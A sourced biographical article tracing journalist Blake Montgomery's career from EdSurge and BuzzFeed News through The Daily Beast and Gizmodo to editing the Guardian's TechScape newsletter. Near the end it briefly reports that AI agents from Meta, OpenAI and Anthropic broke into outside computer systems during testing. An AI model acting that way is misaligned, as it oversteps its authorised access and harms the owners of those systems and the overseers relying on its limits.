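# Blake Montgomery's career in technology journalism

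## EdSurge and BuzzFeed News, to 2019

Blake Montgomery is an American journalist who became the Guardian's US technology editor in autumn 2023 and writes its technology newsletter, TechScape. His first known job in journalism was at EdSurge, a small trade publication in the San Francisco area. He then worked for BuzzFeed News, The Daily Beast and Gizmodo.

Elizabeth Corcoran and Nick Punt founded EdSurge, a news site about technology in education, in 2011. BuzzFeed News, the news operation of the American internet company BuzzFeed, won a Pulitzer Prize before it closed in 2023.

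Montgomery has been both a reporter and an editor. Reporters find stories, interview people and write articles, often on a beat, a subject they cover regularly. Editors choose and assign stories and revise what reporters submit. Because the byline goes to the reporter, most of an editor's work appears under other people's names, so bylines alone give an incomplete record of a career that includes editing.

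Several of the dates below come from Talking Biz News, a trade site on business journalism that announces hires. Roush (2023), in *Guardian hires Montgomery to be US tech editor*, gave the fullest list of his posts, and Ahmed (2022), in *Gizmodo hires Montgomery as deputy editor*, gave nearly the same list up to that point. An earlier Talking Biz News notice, which gives no year, announced his move to The Daily Beast. EdSurge (2016) announced his departure for BuzzFeed. The latest article on his Daily Beast author page, *Blake Montgomery*, is from February 2022. The latest trace of him at the Guardian is an article from August 2026, listed in *Blake Montgomery*, a profile in an automated directory of journalists. The directory also lists articles that only mention him, so an entry there suggests but does not prove that he wrote the article.

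| Outlet | Post | Start | End | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdSurge | Reporter and opinion editor | About summer 2015 (inferred) | Late August 2016 (documented) | EdSurge; Talking Biz News |
| BuzzFeed News | Technology reporter, then breaking news reporter | Autumn 2016 (inferred) | Between November 2018 and July 2019 (inferred) | EdSurge; Roush |
| The Daily Beast | Silicon Valley reporter, then breaking news reporter and editor | July (documented) 2019 (inferred) | About February 2022 (inferred) | Talking Biz News; The Daily Beast |
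| Gizmodo | Deputy editor, later technology news editor | Hire announced 16 February 2022 (documented) | About September 2023 (inferred) | Ahmed; Roush |
| The Guardian | US technology editor | Hire announced 26 September 2023 (documented) | Still there in August 2026 (inferred) | Roush; *Blake Montgomery* |

Montgomery probably joined EdSurge around August 2015, since his colleagues described the period that ended in August 2016 as "his year" there. The year he moved to The Daily Beast is less certain. The notice of the move gave only the month, July, but it described an arrest in November 2018, so he moved in 2019 at the earliest.

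### Stanford and EdSurge

Montgomery holds a BA from Stanford University, as Roush reported. His EdSurge author biography, *Blake Montgomery*, adds that he studied English and was elected to Phi Beta Kappa, an honour society for high-achieving American undergraduates. It also credits him with a nonfiction graphic novel, *A Place Among the Stars*, published by the time he graduated. Neither source gives the year of the degree. The biography introduces him as a technology reporter at The Daily Beast, so it must have been updated after he left EdSurge.

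Between Stanford and EdSurge, Montgomery worked at Cozymeal, which sells cooking classes and meals with private chefs. Talking Biz News gave his title there as content and social media editor, a job closer to marketing than to news. He began reporting at EdSurge.

Montgomery was a reporter and opinion editor at EdSurge, so he had editing experience from the start. He was also one of two people who made the podcast EdSurge On Air. His last episode, published on 28 August 2016, was a farewell. Its advertised topics included his reasons for optimism, his biggest scoop of the year and why he had become "distrustful of edtech company pitches". In the same notice, EdSurge announced that he was leaving to become a technology reporter at BuzzFeed.

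### From technology to the far right at BuzzFeed News

BuzzFeed was still building up its technology coverage in those years. According to Business Insider's *100. Mat Honan*, the company hired Honan, a former Wired writer, at the end of 2014 to open a San Francisco office, and he then recruited 17 reporters to cover technology full time. He promised "aggressive and bold" coverage. Montgomery probably joined this office, given his title and his location in San Francisco, though no source lists him as a member of Honan's staff.

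The earliest trace of his work at BuzzFeed News is a short, routine story about a new feature in the Uber app. On 21 December 2016, The Fader's *Uber Will Now Let You Enter A Friend's Name* (2016) credited BuzzFeed News with a report that passengers could now choose a person, rather than an address, as their destination. The evidence for Montgomery's byline is second-hand and comes from a blog post two days later, *Uber can now Find Your Friends without needing an address from you* (2016), which reproduced part of the BuzzFeed article with his name under it. In the quoted passage, the passenger gives Uber access to the phone's contacts and types a friend's name, and Uber then asks the friend for a location. The friend has 30 minutes to answer, and Uber does not follow the friend after that.

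On 2 August 2017, BuzzFeed News published Montgomery's *PayPal, GoFundMe, And Patreon Banned A Bunch Of People*, which reported that online payment and fundraising companies had spent five months cutting off figures from the "alt-right", a loose far-right movement that had grown up largely online and included open white nationalists. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre confirms the author and date in its repost of the opening, *PayPal, GoFundMe & Patreon ban people associated with the alt-right* (2017).

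Many of these activists lived on small online donations, so losing a PayPal account could hurt them more than losing a social media account. Montgomery reported that PayPal restricted the account of the white supremacist site Occidental Dissent on 1 May and took action against other far-right figures over the next few days. The crowdfunding sites GoFundMe and Patreon removed individual fundraisers between May and July. A French anti-immigration group told him it had to refund €30,000 to donors.

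He also pressed the companies for their reasons. PayPal cited its rule against promoting "hate, violence or racial intolerance" but would not explain individual bans or say which accounts it had closed and which it had only limited. Patreon's co-founder, Jack Conte, had explained that staff judged "manifest observable behavior", meaning conduct captured by a camera or sound recorder, to keep reviewers' own politics out of the decision. Those affected told Montgomery that the companies were silencing the right, and some had started small rival services. He reported that one, Hatreon, had about 130 donors, who gave roughly $3,000 a month in total, and that another had 36 registered members.

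Near the end of the article, Montgomery noted that the owner of Occidental Dissent was using one of the new sites to pay for a van and hotel rooms for a rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Montgomery was in Charlottesville ten days later.

White nationalists had called the Unite the Right rally to oppose the removal of a statue of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. On the afternoon of 12 August, a man drove a car into a crowd of counter-protesters and killed Heather Heyer. President Trump blamed "many sides". Montgomery opened his BuzzFeed News report, *Here's What Really Happened In Charlottesville*, with the reply "Yes, you can blame the Nazis," and built the report around Trump's phrase.

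Montgomery described both sides in Charlottesville throwing bottles and using pepper spray, and he recorded that some left-wing counter-protesters carried rifles. But he argued that the right had come with more weapons and better equipment, ready to use force for a belief in white superiority, and that the car attack had no counterpart on the left. He also noticed that the alt-right behaved differently than it had at earlier rallies in Berkeley and Portland. There it had obtained permits and obeyed the police, which helped its members present themselves as acting in self-defence. In Charlottesville they pushed back against police shields.

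Three days after the rally, the Los Angeles Times' *Who was responsible for the violence in Charlottesville?* (2017) quoted witnesses including Montgomery, a Washington Post reporter, a local photographer and participants from both sides. Montgomery compared the white supremacists to "a paramilitary force" that seemed to have rehearsed its manoeuvres, and said the opposition was "largely winging it". He added that the fights began much as they had at other alt-right rallies, so he had evidently been following the movement for some time.

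On 16 August, shortly after Charlottesville, BuzzFeed News reported that Apple had disabled Apple Pay on three websites that sold white nationalist goods, including sweaters with Nazi logos and a bumper sticker of a car hitting demonstrators. PayPal told the outlet that it had removed 34 sites that were on a list of hate groups compiled by the campaign group Color of Change. Nothing confirms that Montgomery wrote this report, although he had covered the same companies two weeks before.

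Montgomery's authorship is clearer for *Here's Everything You Need To Know About The Antifa Network*, a long BuzzFeed News guide to the other side of the street fights. Like the Charlottesville report, it ends with a note naming him as a reporter in San Francisco. The text is undated but refers to events in August 2017, which place it after the rally. Montgomery argued that the label "antifa", short for anti-fascist, covered scattered local groups with no central command, however unified they looked on television. He described the groups one by one, with membership figures where they would give them. Rose City Antifa, the largest in Portland, counted roughly 40 people.

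The part closest to technology reporting covered fake antifa accounts that pranksters and opponents had set up on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. One such account had invented a rally, and hundreds of Texans turned out to oppose it. Montgomery interviewed the anonymous keeper of a list of 54 genuine accounts, who had blocked about 370 fakes and explained how to spot them. Warning signs included a recent creation date and a feed that dealt only with Trump and his supporters. BuzzFeed News later corrected the guide, which had wrongly named one man as the sole founder of an anti-Trump group.

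After the White House declared 7 November 2017 a national day for the victims of communism, Montgomery wrote on Twitter that "victims of communism" was a white nationalist talking point. He deleted the post and apologised the same day. "I cover white nationalists, and they use that language a lot," he wrote, as TheWrap (2017) reported. BuzzFeed declined to comment to TheWrap, but its editor-in-chief, Ben Smith, defended him against a critic on Twitter, noting that he had apologised very quickly.

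About 14 months after joining as a technology reporter, Montgomery was covering political extremism, and much of that work still involved technology companies. Talking Biz News later listed his subjects at BuzzFeed as hard news, politics, tech and social media. According to Roush, Montgomery was first a technology reporter there and then a breaking news reporter. It is unknown when he changed jobs, and the notes at the end of his 2017 articles describe him only as a reporter.

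### The Seattle arrest, November 2018

In November 2018 Montgomery and his colleague Katie Notopoulos were preparing an article about a man's death. On 4 November he went to an apartment building in Seattle to ask a resident for comment. Residents called the police, who arrested him on suspicion of trespassing. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *BuzzFeed News journalist arrested in Seattle while asking for comment* (2018), he spent almost 24 hours in jail before being released on $1,000 bail. On 6 November a judge granted two residents temporary restraining orders against him. The article appeared under both reporters' names on 15 November, and a judge dismissed the orders on 19 November.

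BuzzFeed's spokesman, Matt Mittenthal, told The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, that Montgomery had only been doing ordinary reporting and called the arrest "outrageous and disproportionate". One resident had alleged in court papers that Montgomery's messages and visit amounted to harassment and stalking, allegations Mittenthal called "completely baseless". The police department asked the Office of Police Accountability, the city office that investigates complaints against Seattle's police, to review the arrest.

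The Seattle Office of Police Accountability (OPA) interviewed Montgomery and the officers, watched the body-camera video and published its finding on 2 July 2019. In the *Closed Case Summary* (2019), the OPA's director held that the arrest was lawful. Montgomery was neither a resident nor a resident's guest, and he had agreed on camera that he was trespassing. Residents also told the officers that they had asked him to stop contacting them, which he denied. But the director added that the officers could have removed him from the building without arresting him.

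The director also found an error in one officer's report. The officer had written that Montgomery admitted following an unknown resident inside, but on the video Montgomery said someone had let him in. The director recommended retraining but thought the difference did not affect the case for trespass. The finding settled whether the arrest was legal but did not resolve BuzzFeed's complaint that a night in jail was out of proportion.

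Prosecutors never pursued a charge, though accounts differ on who decided that and when. The Seattle Office of Police Accountability (OPA) said it was the City Attorney's Office. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker said the "district attorney's office" dropped the charges on 2 October 2019. The OPA's version is the better evidence because it comes from the city itself and the OPA had recorded the outcome three months before the Tracker's date.

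### Leaving BuzzFeed News

No source found so far gives a date or reason for Montgomery's departure from BuzzFeed News. The article of 15 November 2018 is the last dated piece there that is certainly his. Talking Biz News called him a former BuzzFeed reporter when it announced that he would start at The Daily Beast in July. The OPA's July 2019 description of him as a reporter "employed by Buzzfeed News" is poor evidence that he still worked there, because it was restating a complaint from the previous November. Roush and Ahmed both mentioned a period of freelance work without dating it, and it most likely fell between the two jobs.

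## The Daily Beast and Gizmodo, 2019 to 2023

Montgomery had moved from technology to breaking news at BuzzFeed. He returned to technology reporting in July, most likely of 2019, at The Daily Beast, an American news and opinion site, and later switched to breaking news there too. Technology became his main subject again in 2022, when the technology site Gizmodo hired him as an editor.

### Freelance work and the Atlantic article

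The only freelance article identified so far from this period is *The Amazon Publishing Juggernaut* (2019), in The Atlantic. *Amazon wants to become a book publishing powerhouse to hook more Prime* (2019), a blog post that reproduced its opening, dates the article to 8 August, a few weeks after Montgomery was due to start at The Daily Beast. The article mentions books that topped Amazon's charts in early July, so he was still working on it around the time he changed jobs.

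Montgomery opened with four novels that he expected readers of The Atlantic not to know, among them Victoria Helen Stone's *False Step*. All four came from Amazon Publishing, the part of Amazon that acquires and publishes books itself rather than selling those of other publishers. In the preceding months, each had outranked *Where the Crawdads Sing*, then the top novel on the New York Times list, on Amazon's weekly charts of the most-read and most-sold books. A novel could therefore be a best seller among Amazon's ebook customers and remain almost unknown to everyone else.

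Part of the explanation was First Reads, a programme that let paying members of Amazon Prime download a book a month before its release at no extra cost. Many of the books on offer were Amazon's own, and the early downloads sent them up the Kindle chart. *A Fire Sparkling* and *What You Did* both reached the top in early July, although neither was due out until 1 August.

Amazon could also track customers' reading, because its "Most Read" chart counts the ebook pages they turn. A woman who worked with Amazon's authors repeatedly told Montgomery that she wanted those partnerships to last as long as possible. The Atlantic reported that this often led to series, especially of thrillers and mysteries, which sell well as ebooks. Amazon would not let its executives speak to him, so he relied on a 2011 interview in which Jeff Belle, the head of Amazon Publishing, called its customers "voracious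 readers of genre fiction".

The article's subheading gave Amazon's aim as "To own your every reading decision." Jane Friedman's *Links of Interest August 21 2019* (2019), a roundup of publishing news, credits the article to Montgomery and highlights its points that Amazon Publishing was releasing 1,100 titles a year and that the publisher's "ultimate master" might be Prime. If so, Amazon published books partly to give people another reason to join Prime and stay.

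### Technology reporting at The Daily Beast

Talking Biz News announced that Montgomery would cover "tech and Silicon Valley" at The Daily Beast. No source found so far confirms his byline on a particular technology story there in 2019 or 2020. He may have written two reports from late 2019 that fit his beat. Both covered advertisements about vaccines on large internet platforms, in a year when the United States had its worst measles outbreak in decades.

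The Daily Beast's *Facebook Axed Pro-Vaccine Ads, Let Anti-Vaxxer Conspiracies Slip Through*, which Skeptical Science dates to 26 October 2019, examined the stricter policy on vaccine misinformation in advertising that Facebook had announced in February. In October, the company removed all 14 ads that Idaho's health department had bought to promote free vaccinations for children. Over the same period, Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. founded and chaired, placed more than ten ads containing medical conspiracy theories.

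Facebook had blocked dozens of advertisements from the Minnesota Hospital Association in two months, and the association thought that automatic filters were to blame. Its advertisements repeated false claims to correct them, so their wording resembled the misinformation that Facebook was trying to block. Facebook blocked an advertisement that called it a myth that vaccines infect people with the disease, but allowed one that called it a myth that vaccines cause autism, even though both led to the same web page. When the association asked for a second review, a human moderator approved its advertisements, and Facebook acknowledged that the rejections had been mistakes.

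For the later report, *You Won't Believe How Easy It Is to Buy Anti-Vaxx Ads*, The Daily Beast tested Google, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Snapchat by submitting its own openly anti-vaccine advertisements. Google and Twitter approved some of them, while the other four platforms rejected them.

Google accepted ads that read "Don't get vaccinated" and "Vaccines aren't safe", then sent emails suggesting ways to improve their performance. It rejected the mildest one, "Parents for vaccine choice", because it linked to Children's Health Defense, which Google called a "known culprit". Yet when a paediatrician searched for "vaccines" during a phone interview with The Daily Beast, an ad for that group appeared above the results from legitimate health sites.

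Google also let The Daily Beast aim its advertisements at people who searched for phrases such as "vaccines cause autism". The most clicks came from people who had typed only "vaccination", which gave no sign that they opposed vaccines. Twitter approved three promoted posts and appeared to remove the account behind them the next day. The test showed that the checks sometimes failed, but three advertisements were too few to measure how often.

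The case for Montgomery's authorship is circumstantial. The two reports featured the same three anti-vaccine organisations, which suggests that one reporter worked on both. Both also compared a company's published rules with the customers it accepted or refused, as his 2017 BuzzFeed article on payment companies and the far right did.

### Breaking news at The Daily Beast

Montgomery had moved to breaking news by February 2022, when Ahmed described him as a "breaking news editor/reporter". The date of the move is unknown. His Daily Beast author page lists the same two roles and adds that he "previously covered tech and Silicon Valley".

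The articles on that page, most of them from his last weeks there, cover whatever was in the news. One reported the Baltimore Sun's apology for its history of racism. As early as 1837, the paper ran classified ads offering enslaved people for sale or rewards for catching those who had escaped. In another article, Montgomery reported that an executive who had just resigned from CNN, a former top aide to Andrew Cuomo, had coordinated "softball" interviews with Cuomo while he was governor of New York.

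He also wrote about court rulings in the lawsuits over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the singer R. Kelly's request for a new trial, and the Texas lieutenant governor, who had sent voters ballot application envelopes with the wrong address. The Daily Beast also listed articles by him on the Canadian truckers' protests, new rules for transgender swimmers and a wildlife refuge that conspiracy theorists had targeted.

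In this work, Montgomery wrote about technology companies mainly when someone connected with them was in the news for reasons unrelated to the companies' products or policies. The stories included a Meta executive's departure over sexual messages to a child and the killing of an Uber driver whose dashboard camera had recorded her pleas.

Montgomery worked fast. The file names of the images accompanying the Uber article and a report on a television actress's death show that they were captured less than an hour apart on the afternoon of 18 February 2022, so he was probably working on both stories that day. Talking Biz News had announced his move to Gizmodo two days earlier, so he evidently kept reporting for The Daily Beast afterward.

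Montgomery covered Silicon Valley for The Daily Beast as a reporter and worked as an editor in a later job in breaking news. Short accounts of his career can give the impression that he ran the site's technology coverage, because they mention Silicon Valley and the word "editor" close together, but none of the sources found shows that he did. The site had a senior technology editor at some point, but The Daily Beast's *Taylor Hatmaker*, an undated author page, gives that title to Hatmaker, a former TechCrunch reporter.

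### Editing technology news at Gizmodo

Gizmodo began in 2002 as one of the first technology news blogs and also covers science and internet culture. On 16 February 2022, Ahmed reported that Montgomery would join it as "a deputy editor editing tech news and managing a team of reporters". When the Guardian hired Montgomery in September 2023, Roush gave his Gizmodo title as "technology news editor".

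No source mentions a promotion or any other change of job between those dates. On 16 August 2022, six months after the hiring notice, OnePitch (2022), which makes the podcast *Coffee with a Journalist*, was already using the newer title. It introduced Montgomery as Gizmodo's "tech news editor" and said he oversaw a team of reporters covering technology news, the same duties Ahmed had described in February.

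Most likely, "deputy editor" was his rank and "technology news editor" described his work. A deputy editor is often second in command of a whole publication, but Gizmodo has also used the title more narrowly. A later Gizmodo staff list includes James Whitbrook as deputy editor under io9, the site's science fiction and fantasy section, and shows a separate team for technology news. The list dates from after Montgomery's time there, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

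Montgomery's job at Gizmodo was the first in which he is on record as managing technology reporters. He had covered technology himself at three publications. He had also edited opinion articles at EdSurge and breaking news at The Daily Beast, but no description of either job mentions a team.

The podcast also touched on how journalists deal with people who want coverage. Its host, OnePitch co-founder Beck Bamberger, regularly asks journalists about their newsrooms and how much email they receive, according to OnePitch. Montgomery talked about his love of writing, how to build a working relationship with him and what he thought of embargoes, in which a journalist receives information early in return for holding the story until an agreed time. Technology companies often use embargoes for product announcements.

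No Gizmodo article under Montgomery's own byline has turned up so far, which is less surprising for an editor than for a reporter. The site's output during his time there gives some idea of its technology coverage, although no source documents his part in any particular story. According to Gizmodo's *Kyle Barr*, Barr joined as a breaking news reporter in 2022 and covered layoffs, data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) and Netflix's campaign against password sharing. Barr also wrote about artificial intelligence, including voice actors' fears of what it would do to their work.

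OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Gizmodo (2022) had asked the chatbot to write a Gizmodo article about large language models, the technology behind it. The staff asked for specific examples and a light, casual tone. They wanted to see whether ChatGPT could copy the site's style and get its facts right, and had expected it to do fairly well. They published the result under the headline "ChatGPT Wrote a Terrible Gizmodo Article".

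A more conventional report followed, which Music Business Worldwide's *SoundHound axes nearly 50% of staff less than a year after IPO* dates to 13 January 2023. SoundHound made voice recognition software for customers such as Mercedes-Benz and Snap. Three laid-off employees told Gizmodo that the company had dismissed about 200 people, nearly half of those who remained after an earlier round of cuts. Gizmodo had also seen the chief executive's email to staff, in which he wrote that investors doubted whether SoundHound had "the heart to let go of its people".

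The laid-off employees said their severance would be two weeks' pay with no health insurance, and that they would get the money only if SoundHound raised more from investors. They spoke anonymously to avoid putting the severance at risk. SoundHound did not answer Gizmodo's requests for comment.

Eleven days later, SoundHound announced that it had raised $25 million. In Gizmodo's *SoundHound Raises $25 Million After Laying Off Nearly Half Its Employees*, a spokesperson confirmed that the company would pay the severance, and two former employees then showed the site emails promising the money on 31 January. The follow-up also reported that SoundHound had told the US financial regulator it had cut roughly 40% of its workforce, less than the nearly half its former employees had estimated.

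## The Guardian and TechScape, since 2023

On 26 September 2023, Roush reported that Montgomery was leaving Gizmodo to become US technology editor of the Guardian. Montgomery later wrote that he had started on the day Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went on trial. That was probably 3 October 2023, when jury selection began, though he may have meant 4 October, when the lawyers made their opening statements.

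### The editor's job

The best description of the post comes from an undated Guardian job advertisement on Talking Biz News. The advertisement was probably for the vacancy that Montgomery filled or an earlier one, since he still held the post in August 2026.

The Guardian wanted an experienced editor to "spearhead US technology coverage". The editor would work with the US technology reporters on daily news, features and "enterprise" stories, which reporters develop from their own ideas rather than in response to events. The editor would also work with other parts of the US newsroom on stories where technology met politics, business or culture, and with the UK and Australian offices. Candidates needed a network of freelance writers and the ability to explain to readers around the world what was at stake. The paper named its priorities as equity, democracy, climate justice and holding the powerful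 to account.

The advertisement does not mention a newsletter. Montgomery took that on a year after he arrived.

### Taking over TechScape

Alex Hern wrote the TechScape newsletter until 2024. Roush reported in *Guardian tech editor Hern is departing* that Hern was leaving the Guardian after 11 years, during which he had covered malware, privacy, virtual reality and artificial intelligence. Montgomery took over the newsletter with the issue of 8 October 2024 and kept his existing post.

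Montgomery introduced himself to readers partly by describing his reporting history, including his 2018 arrest in Seattle. He planned to cover the week's main technology news, odd technology niches and the Guardian's own reporting, and to give practical tips. The US presidential election was four weeks away, and his early issues dealt largely with Elon Musk, Donald Trump and the heads of technology companies.

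Colleagues write the newsletter when Montgomery is away. In June 2026, Robins-Early wrote *Elon Musk's unprecedented accumulation of wealth* in place of "your usual host Blake Montgomery", who was on holiday. That issue covered the stock market debut of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and a US government order limiting the use of Anthropic's most advanced AI model. Bhuiyan and Kerr stood in for another issue, *The trillion-dollar AI arms race is here*, and asked how spending on AI by Google, Amazon and Meta would harm the planet, creative workers and the electricity grid. The newsletter's attention to AI companies was therefore not only Montgomery's choice.

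### AI companies fill the beat

By 2026, almost all of Montgomery's known articles dealt at least partly with AI. The automated directory of journalists lists 21 Guardian articles under his name from April to August of that year, and the only exception is about Trump's income from cryptocurrency. Two of the others, both about Trump's trip to China, appear to be versions of the same newsletter.

The directory's short article summaries are a fair guide to each article's subject and general argument, but not to Montgomery's wording. For one August issue, the summary matches the topics he announced in his introduction. The entries include both news reports and newsletters. Montgomery probably wrote the newsletters, because he was TechScape's regular host and his substitutes introduced themselves by name. His part in the news reports is less certain, because the directory does not show whether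 he shared a byline.

### DeepSeek and Chinese competition

The newsletter was already following competition between American and Chinese AI companies in January 2025. The Guardian published *How do you solve a problem like DeepSeek?* (2025) on 28 January. This report relies on an automated summary that gives no byline, but the article is probably Montgomery's because it covered several of the week's stories, as TechScape does, and appeared while he was host.

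DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had released R1, an openly available model that performed similarly to leading American systems with far fewer resources. The article discussed R1 alongside expensive American plans. Trump had just announced Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI infrastructure, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Meta planned to raise its capital spending to $65 billion, largely to expand its data centres.

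R1 cast doubt on whether only companies with enormous budgets could build leading models. It also raised concerns about whether US trade restrictions were holding China back, and affected the share price of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. The summary includes these concerns but no opinion from Montgomery on how the United States should respond.

Montgomery probably returned to the subject in July 2026, in *Headaches for Silicon Valley as China chips away*. By then several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, were challenging American ones with capable models, often free to download. The Chinese state subsidized this work, while Google struggled with delays to its Gemini 3.5 model. Some members of the Trump administration wanted to restrict access to Chinese systems. The newsletter contrasted Beijing's unified approach with the divisions among American officials and companies.

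### The Musk v OpenAI trial

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit and later started a rival company, xAI. He sued OpenAI and Altman, its chief executive, alleging that they had abandoned OpenAI's original mission by turning it into a profit-making business. The case reached a federal court in California in late April 2026.

*Elon Musk and Sam Altman face off in court*, a news report from that month, described Musk's demands for damages, the removal of OpenAI's leaders and a reversal of its restructuring. OpenAI replied that he had supported the change years earlier and that his money was a donation, not an investment. Potential jurors held mixed opinions of Musk and of AI, though most said they could be impartial.

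In *The personal pettiness of the Elon Musk v OpenAI trial*, a newsletter also from April, Montgomery apparently argued that the dispute was about personal grievances rather than AI safety or the public benefit. According to the directory, he thought that the testimony and the documents disclosed for the trial had exposed quarrels between the people involved but revealed little of value about how to govern AI.

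He made this judgement in an issue published in April, which could reflect only the first few days of testimony. The court expected the trial to last about three weeks, and the verdict came on 18 May. OpenAI argued in its defence that Musk was acting out of resentment, so personal motives were part of the legal argument as well as a distraction from it.

Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, explained that the nine jurors rejected the case in less than two hours without ruling on its core claims, including whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission. According to *How Sam Altman's victory over Elon Musk clears way for OpenAI's trillion-dollar ambitions*, they rejected it because Musk had sued after the legal deadline. The result protected OpenAI's for-profit structure and its plans to go public. Musk intended to appeal, and the two sides disagreed over whether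 he had lost on a technicality or on the substance.

TechScape returned to the case in May with *What did we learn from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's courtroom drama?* The issue concluded that the verdict left open the larger questions about AI safety, governance and the concentration of power, and that the case was a sign of how much influence a few technology leaders had over the industry.

Murray and Andhov's account supports this conclusion, because a jury that rejects a claim because it was filed too late does not decide whether the claim is true. The account is weaker support for the April argument, which was about the evidence rather than the verdict, since testimony can reveal a lot about how a company makes decisions even if the jury never rules on them. In both issues Montgomery was commenting on one lawsuit, and neither summary includes a view on how dangerous AI is.

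### Stock market filings and Anthropic's call for a pause

The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI's stock market listing, but its rival Anthropic filed first. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the document that US regulators review before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic had not decided the number or price of the shares, and the filing did not commit it to selling any.

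The directory credits Montgomery with the Guardian report *Anthropic confidentially files for initial public offering on US stock market*. A recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, making it the most valuable start-up, ahead of OpenAI. The report mentioned strong demand for Anthropic's Claude products, the company's growing political lobbying and its court fight with the Trump administration over Pentagon restrictions.

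OpenAI also filed confidentially later that month. *OpenAI confidentially files for initial public offering on US stock market* gave an expected valuation of more than $850 billion. It noted that the company had struggled to repeat ChatGPT's success and faced lawsuits over the chatbot's alleged harms. Another June report in the directory covered one of these suits, in which a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to her daughter's suicide. OpenAI responded that the conversations had involved an older model and that it was still improving its safety systems.

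The newsletter stated more openly which company was winning. *Anthropic surges as OpenAI struggles to keep up*, apparently written between the two filings, put Anthropic ahead because of its revenue growth and successful products, and said OpenAI's competing products were losing ground. It also discussed Anthropic's public alliance with Pope Leo, whose encyclical had warned of the social harm AI could do.

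Three days after its filing, Anthropic published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company warned that within two years AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors, with less and less human involvement. It called on the leading AI companies to slow or pause development of their most advanced models.

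Montgomery probably discussed the contrast in *All signs point to Trump pushing AI growth*, a June issue mainly about the president's support for rapid expansion, light regulation and possible government investment in AI companies. The newsletter contrasted Anthropic's appeal for a pause with its planned listing and its continued work on stronger models. It questioned the company's motives at a time when Anthropic was competing with OpenAI, and described a tension between the industry's language about safety and its commercial incentives.

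Fudan University also pointed out how close together the filing and the appeal came. The timing shows that Anthropic had a financial interest in how investors and the public saw it, but not why it made the appeal. An industry-wide pause might have helped Anthropic keep its lead, but it would also have delayed the new models on which the company's growth partly depended. The newsletter's summary contains the question about motives, but neither an answer nor Montgomery's opinion on whether a pause was a good idea.

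The issue also described Trump's policy at only one moment. In May, *Trump heads to China to spread the gospel of American tech* had described the president moving towards Chinese-style rules and possibly requiring White House review of the most advanced models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to national security assessments by the US Department of Commerce. The order limiting Anthropic's model, which Robins-Early covered while Montgomery was on holiday, was another case of the administration intervening in the industry it wanted to grow.

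### Datacentres, energy and prices

Montgomery also used AI companies' spending on computing to write about the environment, one of the priorities in the Guardian's job advertisement. *Big tech's lofty climate goals wrecked by energy-hungry AI*, from July 2026, reported that emissions had risen by 25% at Google and 16% at Amazon, and that Microsoft was likely to announce a similar increase. These three companies and Meta had promised to reach net zero emissions, but all four were turning to fossil fuels to power their AI datacentres.

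"Wrecked" is a strong judgement for the headline to make. The emissions figures show that the companies were moving away from their targets, but a rise now does not prove that they will miss a deadline still years away. Editors, rather than the writer, often write headlines, and the summary is milder, describing the companies as moving further from their pledges.

A news report from the same month, *Trump rails against New York's statewide datacenter moratorium*, covered the political side of the dispute. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had stopped new hyperscale datacentres, the largest kind, for one year while regulators wrote environmental and energy standards. Trump objected that the state would lose jobs and its competitors would benefit, and he warned of losing AI development to China. Public opposition had led to similar measures elsewhere, including in Seattle.

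Montgomery's newsletter had already looked in May at how the building boom might affect shoppers. *AI costs are coming to consumers* explained that datacentres were using so many memory chips that chip prices were soaring. Apple and the main computer makers warned that their products would become more expensive, while the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix made record profits. The same issue reported that workers at Google DeepMind were seeking union recognition, partly over concerns about military uses of AI.

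In June, *Rocky week for AI as shares slump but no sign of crash – yet* considered whether investors were losing confidence in AI spending. Falls at Alphabet, Samsung and SK Hynix had spread to other technology shares, but most of the longer-term gains remained, and strong results from the memory maker Micron suggested a recovery was possible.

### August 2026 and after

The most securely attributed of these pieces is *Meta's legal jeopardy is growing by the day*, a TechScape issue from August 2026. In it, Montgomery introduced himself as "US tech editor at the Guardian" and said he would cover Meta's legal troubles and what AI meant for cybersecurity "in an era of private cyberattacks".

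The first concerned a California trial in which 29 state attorneys general accused Meta of designing addictive products that harmed children. They sought up to $200 billion and limits on features such as infinite scroll. *Meta faces expensive child safety reckoning*, another August issue, discussed earlier rulings against the company and warned that settlements might change little, partly because AI age checks had shortcomings.

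For the second subject, according to the directory, Montgomery connected two recent developments. Trump had signed a policy that would let private companies carry out limited cyber-operations against foreign criminals under government direction. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, had broken into outside computer systems during testing. The newsletter raised the concern that such tools could turn private businesses into attackers and sharpen the rivalry between the United States and China.

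No report of a later job change has turned up for the period to December 2026. TechScape was still running on 20 October, when The Guardian's *Technology*, an automated feed of the paper's articles, carried an issue on AI-generated music and SpaceX's effect on Ukraine. The feed does not name the writer, so the August issue is the latest firm evidence that Montgomery held the job. The directory lists him in the United Kingdom, but this may reflect where the Guardian is based, and his own description of his post mentions only the United States.
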